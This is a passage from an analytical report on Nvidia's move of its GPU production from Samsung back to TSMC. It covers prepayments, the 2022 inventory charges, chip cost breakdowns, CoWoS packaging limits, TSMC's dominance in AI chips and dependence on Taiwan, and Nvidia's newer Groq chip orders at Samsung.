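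Nvidia's figures covered all its suppliers, and it did not name any of them. In remarks quoted by Patel, Huang said Nvidia had secured supply from the leading foundry and from suppliers of substrates, packaging and testing. The $6.90 billion also included ordinary orders for parts.

Estimates of TSMC's share vary widely. *TSMC Throws Down a $40B-$44B Gauntlet, Far Surpassing Intel And Samsung* (Patel, 2022) puts Nvidia's advance payments to TSMC at more than $3 billion, which would be nearly all of the $3.43 billion in the new agreements, though it notes that Nvidia also paid packaging and test firms. In September 2022, SemiAnalysis gave the more cautious figure of "more than $1B". Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Gets Billions in Pre-Payments for Fab Capacity* reports that TSMC held about $3.8 billion of such payments at the end of September 2021, but TSMC did not identify the customers, so its accounts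 don't show how much came from Nvidia.

Patel gave two reasons why TSMC asked Nvidia for so much. The first was that Nvidia had switched between foundries. AMD, a loyal customer, had only $355 million in prepaid supply agreements in the third quarter of 2021, and Patel believed most of this was for substrates. The second reason was that Nvidia wanted far more capacity than before, and Patel wrote that TSMC was collecting advance payments to build capacity beyond what it had planned.

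The case of Broadcom, which makes networking chips, suggests that growth mattered at least as much as loyalty. Broadcom also used several foundries, though mainly TSMC. Patel reported that it still paid little or nothing in advance for TSMC's newest processes. It was growing slowly and did not want much more capacity. But TSMC was also requiring long-term agreements from Qualcomm, which had switched foundries as Nvidia had.

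Paying in advance ties up cash and makes it harder to cut orders. It does not necessarily make a wafer more expensive, since the money may go toward the wafers themselves. Nvidia also paid some suppliers extra to secure capacity, and it said in its annual report that these premiums and its deposits had increased its product costs.

### The fall in demand in 2022

Nvidia's *2023 Annual Report* described a supply chain that "swung from severe shortage to excess". The company's gaming revenue fell 44%, from $3.62 billion in the quarter to 1 May 2022 to $2.04 billion in the next, and then fell to $1.57 billion in the quarter after that. Nvidia blamed the weak economy and said it could not measure how much of the fall came from cryptocurrency miners buying fewer cards. The trade publication GfxSpeak, in *Nvidia Q2 FY23 results*, called Nvidia an above-average manager of inventory but noted that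 this was the second time it had misread the cryptocurrency market.

Nvidia had to write off part of what it had bought and ordered. Its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results* reports a $1.22 billion charge for inventory and related reserves in the quarter to 31 July. About $570 million was for stock Nvidia already held, and about $650 million was for orders it no longer expected to need and penalties for cancelling orders or not using capacity. Together with a smaller charge for warranties, this cut Nvidia's gross margin from 65.5% to 43.5% in one quarter. Kress linked the charges to long-term commitments Nvidia had made during the shortage.

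Most of these losses involved older chips and were not a cost of moving to TSMC. Nvidia attributed its full-year inventory charges of $2.17 billion largely to excess Ampere products for gaming and data centres, none of which used 4N wafers. That total includes a $702 million charge in the quarter to 30 October, which resulted largely from lower demand for data-centre products in China, according to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2022).

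The surplus made Nvidia's commitments for new chips awkward. On 1 July, Tom's Hardware's *AMD, Apple, and Nvidia Reportedly Cutting Back on TSMC 5nm Orders* relayed a DigiTimes report that Nvidia wanted to cut its 5nm-family orders. TSMC reportedly refused, but agreed to delay the first deliveries, possibly until early 2023. Nvidia would not confirm or deny this. TechSpot carried the same DigiTimes report, so its article is not independent confirmation.

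Nvidia began selling the RTX 4090 in October 2022 and was shipping the H100 by then, so it cannot have delayed all its deliveries until 2023. A shorter or partial delay is plausible. SemiAnalysis heard rumours that Nvidia had postponed Ada production by a quarter to give the market time to absorb older cards. In November, DigiTimes' *TSMC 7nm process capacity utilization falling rapidly* cited sources saying Nvidia was adjusting its RTX 40 orders and delaying deliveries, while placing new orders for the A100 and H100.

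Nvidia's accounts show a large reduction in its commitments over the same months:

| Date | Outstanding supply obligations | Prepaid supply agreements | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2022 | $9.59 billion | $3.06 billion | $3.16 billion |
| 31 July 2022 | $9.22 billion | $3.14 billion | $3.89 billion |
| 30 October 2022 | $7.02 billion | $3.14 billion | $4.45 billion |
| 29 January 2023 | $4.92 billion | $3.45 billion | $5.16 billion |

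These figures do not prove that TSMC let Nvidia cancel orders, because an obligation also ends when the supplier delivers the goods. Nvidia's inventory rose by $2 billion over the period, partly because new Hopper and Ada products were arriving. The cancellation penalties show that Nvidia cancelled some orders, but it did not name the suppliers. In its annual report, Nvidia warned that it might be unable to reduce its commitments as fast as its revenue fell, "or at all", and said that non-cancellable orders had made its losses worse.

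The excess did not last. By the end of April 2023, Nvidia's supply obligations had risen again, to $7.27 billion, according to its *Q1FY24 CFO Commentary*.

### Why the wafer price matters less for AI chips

Epoch AI's estimate for the B200, a later data-centre chip, shows that the wafer can be a small part of an AI chip's cost. The B200 has two processor dies of about 800 mm² each, made on 4NP. About 65 dies fit on a wafer, so at $17,000 per wafer each die costs about $260 before yield losses. Epoch AI assumes that 40–70% of dies work, which brings the cost of two good dies to about $900.

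| Part of the B200 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Processor dies | $900 |
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 |
| Packaging | $1,100 |
| Losses from faulty packaging | about $1,000 |
| Total, including other components | about $6,400 |

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* compares that cost with reported selling prices of $30,000 to $40,000. Doubling the wafer price would add $900, or at most 3% of the selling price. Doubling the cost of the AD102 would add $190, or 12% of the RTX 4090's retail price, and Nvidia receives only part of that price when another company builds and sells the card.

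The B200 estimate is uncertain, especially for packaging, where Epoch AI estimates losses of $420 to $1,700. It also leaves out research and software costs, and Nvidia sells most of these chips inside larger systems that probably have lower margins. The conclusion about wafers still holds because the dies cost so much less than the price of the chip.

After the move, Nvidia's gross margin rose from 63.3% in the quarter to January 2023 to 76.0% a year later, even though its fastest-growing products used 4N wafers. Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary* attributed the increase mainly to data-centre sales led by Hopper, with some help from lower component costs.

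## How far the move concentrated AI chips at TSMC

TSMC had made Nvidia's flagship data-centre chips all along, so the return from Samsung did not change who made the processors that companies used to train their largest models. It moved Nvidia's gaming and workstation chips to TSMC, along with the chips in its smaller data-centre cards, which mostly run trained AI models or process graphics and video.

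### Which products moved

| Product line | Ampere generation | Next generation |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship data-centre chip | A100: TSMC N7 | H100: TSMC 4N |
| Larger general-purpose data-centre card | A40: Samsung 8N | L40: TSMC 4N |
| Smaller general-purpose data-centre card | A10: Samsung 8N | L4: TSMC 4N |
| Top workstation card | RTX A6000: Samsung 8N | RTX 6000 Ada: TSMC 4N |
| Top gaming card | RTX 3090 Ti: Samsung 8N | RTX 4090: TSMC 4N |

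The A10 and A40 both use the GA102 chip. Of their successors, the L40 uses AD102 and the 72-watt L4 uses the smaller AD104. The chip in the A30, one of the smaller Ampere cards, was already made at TSMC because it is a cut-down A100 chip.

Many people also run AI models on gaming cards, so Nvidia's move shifted some AI computing to TSMC, though not the part that mattered most to the largest developers. In October 2023 the US government restricted exports of one such card, the RTX 4090, to China as part of its controls on AI chips.

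Nvidia never left Samsung completely. Orin, its processor for cars and robots, stayed on Samsung's 8nm process. According to press reports, Samsung also uses an 8nm process to make the chip Nvidia designed for Nintendo's Switch 2, a games console released in 2025. Both chips use the Ampere design, and moving them to TSMC would have meant redoing much of their physical layout.

### One process for gaming and AI

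In the Ampere generation, Nvidia could not use spare Samsung wafers to make more A100s. Once Hopper and Ada Lovelace were both on 4N, it could ask TSMC to start fewer wafers of one and more of the other. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Allegedly Shifts RTX 4090 Production Over to H100 Hopper GPUs* (2022) relayed a MyDrivers claim that Nvidia had done this by October 2022. Tom's Hardware could not confirm the claim but noted that TSMC could easily make the switch because both chips ran on the same production lines.

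Nvidia had a strong incentive to use its wafers for H100s rather than RTX 4090s. By the formula used earlier, a wafer holds about 63 H100 dies or 89 of the AD102 dies used in the RTX 4090. Tom's Hardware put the price of an H100 at $10,000, so before yield losses a wafer of them would bring in about $630,000, compared with $142,000 for a wafer of RTX 4090s at $1,599 each. The H100 needs more expensive memory and packaging, but those costs are far too small to close the gap.

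DigiTimes reported in November 2022 that Nvidia was adjusting its RTX 40 orders while ordering more A100s and H100s. Weak demand for gaming cards would explain this shift more simply than the new US restrictions on chip sales to China, which Tom's Hardware suggested as a possible cause. The restrictions would make sense as a cause only if Nvidia was hurrying to ship H100s before the rules took full effect.

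Such a change takes months to have any effect. Each chip design needs its own masks, so TSMC cannot turn a half-finished AD102 wafer into H100s. Epoch AI assumes the foundry makes a die about 16 weeks before the finished AI chip ships. On that assumption, extra H100 dies made in October 2022 would have reached customers in about February 2023.

### The packaging limit

TSMC has to join each H100 die to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the die can be used. It uses CoWoS, a packaging method that places the die and the memory side by side on a base with very fine wiring. GeForce cards use ordinary memory chips on the circuit board, so they do not need CoWoS. Switching wafers from GeForce to the H100 therefore gives Nvidia more H100 dies but no extra capacity to package them.

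This may not have mattered in October 2022, since TSMC dates the surge in demand for CoWoS to 2023. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, but Epoch AI has collected outside estimates, which count the wafers TSMC can process with CoWoS each month:

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |

CoWoS packaging capacity grew almost fivefold in two years but was still scarce. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and over 90% of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of the wafers made on 3nm to 5nm processes. It concludes that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production that year. If Nvidia had moved more 4N wafers from GeForce to AI chips, it would mostly have gotten dies that TSMC could not yet package.

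Blackwell stayed on 4N and 4NP, but Nvidia's 2026 data-centre design, Rubin, uses TSMC's 3nm family. Nvidia therefore can't turn wafers meant for its current GeForce cards into more Rubin chips, although it can probably still use that capacity for Blackwell.

Other companies moved to 3nm at the same time. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* lists Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI350X alongside Rubin. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* estimates that AI accelerators, together with the central processors and networking chips that support them, will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3nm output in 2026. Phone chips and other processors take up the rest, so TSMC has no 3nm capacity to spare and wafers have become a bottleneck too.

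### Nvidia's share of TSMC's revenue

TSMC's annual reports list each customer that provides at least 10% of its revenue, but only by letter. The largest in 2025 was almost certainly Nvidia. PCGamesN's *Nvidia beats Apple to become chipmaker TSMC's biggest customer* quotes Huang saying that Nvidia now holds that position, and Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Surpasses Apple to Become TSMC's Largest Customer Amid AI Boom* also names Nvidia. Apple had been the largest for more than a decade, according to Creative Strategies' *The Reordering To AI/HPC*, which also projects both companies' shares for 2026.

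| Year | Nvidia | Apple |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | under 10% | 23% |
| 2023 | under 10% | 25% |
| 2024 | 12% | 22% |
| 2025 | 19% | 17% |
| 2026 (projected) | 22% | 18% |

The 2022 figure follows from TSMC's statement that its second-largest customer provided less than 10% of revenue that year. The second-largest customer provided 11% in 2023, but TSMC's customer table indicates that this was a different company from the one that provided 12% in 2024.

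This timing suggests that the 2022 move did much less than the AI boom to make Nvidia important to TSMC. In 2023, the first full year after GeForce returned, Nvidia still accounted for less than 10% of TSMC's revenue. Its payments to TSMC roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, to NT$727 billion (about $23 billion). The 2023 figure may understate the effect of the move, however, because Nvidia was still selling off surplus older gaming chips early that year and needed fewer new ones.

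TSMC's revenue from Nvidia in 2025 was nearly twice the revenue of Samsung's entire foundry business, which Focus Taiwan reports as $12.63 billion.

### TSMC's share of AI chips

TSMC's share of AI chips is higher than its share of the whole foundry market, which includes simpler chips that many other companies can make. Focus Taiwan, citing the research firm TrendForce, reports that TSMC's share of foundry revenue rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025. It reached 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). Another research firm, Counterpoint, put the shares at 73% and 7% in the first quarter.

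TSMC puts its 2025 share of the industry at only 40%, but it defines the industry more broadly, including packaging, testing, mask-making and companies that manufacture their own non-memory chips.

For AI chips, one way to estimate TSMC's share is to add up the computing power sold by each designer. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* does this for the last quarter of 2025, converting each company's chips into the equivalent number of H100s:

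| Designer | H100 equivalents shipped | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

All of these companies rely on TSMC for their main AI chips except Huawei, which US export rules bar from using TSMC. That gives TSMC about 97% of the total. The true figure is probably a little lower, because the comparison leaves out smaller designers, some of which use other foundries. DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026) gives a looser figure of over 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

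### How much the move contributed

If Nvidia had left GeForce at Samsung, TSMC's share of AI computing power would probably have been almost the same. Nvidia's contribution to that computing power comes overwhelmingly from its flagship chips, which TSMC had made all along. Google, AMD and Amazon, which together account for nearly a third of the total, chose TSMC for their own reasons.

Packaging gave all of them another reason to stay with TSMC. A company that needs CoWoS has to buy it from TSMC anyway, and it is simpler to buy the die from the same supplier.

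Samsung's problems with later processes also made it hard for any of these companies to leave TSMC. According to an article reposted on SemiWiki, Samsung's 3nm process had a yield of 20% and lost customers as a result. The same article estimates 2nm yields of 55–60%. Taiwan Sun's *Samsung Foundry rebound gathers pace on AI chip wins*, summarising a Korea Herald report, puts the 2nm yield above 60% in early 2026 and notes that mass production usually needs about 70% to be economical. Samsung has not published these yields, so the figures are only rough indications.

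The move may have contributed to Samsung's problems. GeForce had given Samsung steady orders for large, demanding chips, and foundries improve their processes partly by making such chips in volume. But Samsung's 3nm process differs greatly from its 8nm one, and there is no direct evidence that losing GeForce held Samsung back.

### Dependence on Taiwan

The move more clearly increased Nvidia's own exposure to TSMC. In 2021, a shutdown at TSMC would have stopped production of the A100, but Samsung could have kept making GeForce chips, the A40 and the A10. By 2023, the same shutdown would have stopped production of nearly all of Nvidia's new GPUs.

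Most of TSMC's production is in Taiwan, where earthquakes are common and which China claims as its territory. By TSMC's figures, its four largest sites, all in Taiwan, had capacity for about 13 million of the 17 million wafers it could make in 2025, and its smaller Taiwanese plants add to that. A war or blockade could therefore cut off most of the world's supply of AI chips, which is why DW calls Taiwan a potential chokepoint.

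TSMC's main alternative to Taiwan for making advanced chips is Arizona. Its first plant there began volume production of 4nm chips in the last quarter of 2024, so it can make Blackwell chips. In October 2025, Nvidia presented the first Blackwell wafer from Arizona. TrendForce's *TSMC's 2025 Overseas Split* (2026) reports that TSMC's Arizona business made a profit in 2025.

But Arizona reduces the dependence less than its 4nm output suggests, because the newest AI chips now use 3nm. TSMC has finished the building for its second Arizona plant, which will make 3nm and more advanced chips, but according to its annual report for 2025, it was still installing the plant's basic systems. It had also started building a third plant and announced plans for three more.

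TSMC plans two advanced packaging plants in Arizona, but it is currently expanding packaging in the Taiwanese cities of Chiayi and Tainan. Unless another company packages them, AI dies made in Arizona still have to go to Taiwan before Nvidia can sell them. TSMC does not publish Arizona's share of its advanced production, so it is hard to estimate how many chips Nvidia could still get if the Taiwanese plants stopped.

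### Nvidia's new orders at Samsung

In March 2026, Huang confirmed that Samsung was making the Groq LP30, an Nvidia chip for inference (running trained AI models). Nvidia announced full mass production in August (Shaik, 2026, *Samsung Foundry begins full mass production of Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX chip*). Samsung makes the chip on its 4nm process, which is far more advanced than the 8nm process it used for GeForce.

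Groq originally chose Samsung for this chip line. It was an independent start-up when it announced in 2023 that Samsung would make its next chip on 4nm, and Nvidia licensed Groq's technology only in December 2025. Groq's first chip kept all its data in memory on the die and used no HBM. If the LP30 works the same way, Nvidia can increase production without using TSMC's scarce CoWoS capacity.

Nvidia's Groq 3 order at Samsung is substantial. Wang (2026), in *Samsung Foundry sees higher 4nm volumes as Nvidia ramps Groq 3*, reports an estimate of about 10,000 wafers a month, rising above 15,000 in 2027. DIGITIMES's *NVIDIA甫宣布Groq 3 LPX量產 三星4奈米LPU良率傳突破80%* (2026) relays a rumour that more than 80% of the dies work.

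Samsung's prices are not public, but even at the $17,000 that Epoch AI estimates for a TSMC 4NP wafer, 10,000 wafers a month from Samsung would cost Nvidia about $2 billion a year. That is 6% of the $33 billion that Creative Strategies expects Nvidia to pay TSMC in 2026, but about a sixth of Samsung's annual foundry revenue at the rate of the second quarter of 2026.

The Groq order looks larger when measured in wafers. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used 32,000 to 35,000 advanced wafers a month for AI chips in 2025, and the order equals nearly a third of that. However, at $17,000 each, those wafers would have cost only about $7 billion over the year, while Nvidia alone paid TSMC about $23 billion. Packaging, gaming chips and other products must explain much of the difference, but Epoch AI may also have underestimated the number of wafers. Cost is therefore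 a better guide to how much of Nvidia's business has gone to Samsung.

Nvidia may give Samsung more work. After meeting Huang in Seoul in June, Samsung's chip chief, Jun Young-hyun, said the companies were already working together on Groq and self-driving chips, using 4nm and 8nm processes, and were discussing future projects. Tech Times' *Samsung Pursues Nvidia HBM4E Supply and LP40 Foundry Work After Seoul Bilateral* (2026) reports that the projects under discussion include the LP40, the next Groq chip.

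Other TSMC customers are considering Samsung too. TechSpot's *Samsung's foundry is booming as TSMC struggles with demand* (2026) cites a Nikkei Asia report that Google may have Samsung make a key part of its TPUs, and that AMD is also working with Samsung. But Samsung has no 4nm capacity left until 2028 and is offering customers its 5nm process instead, according to Shaik's *Samsung Foundry's 4nm production fully booked through next year* (2026).
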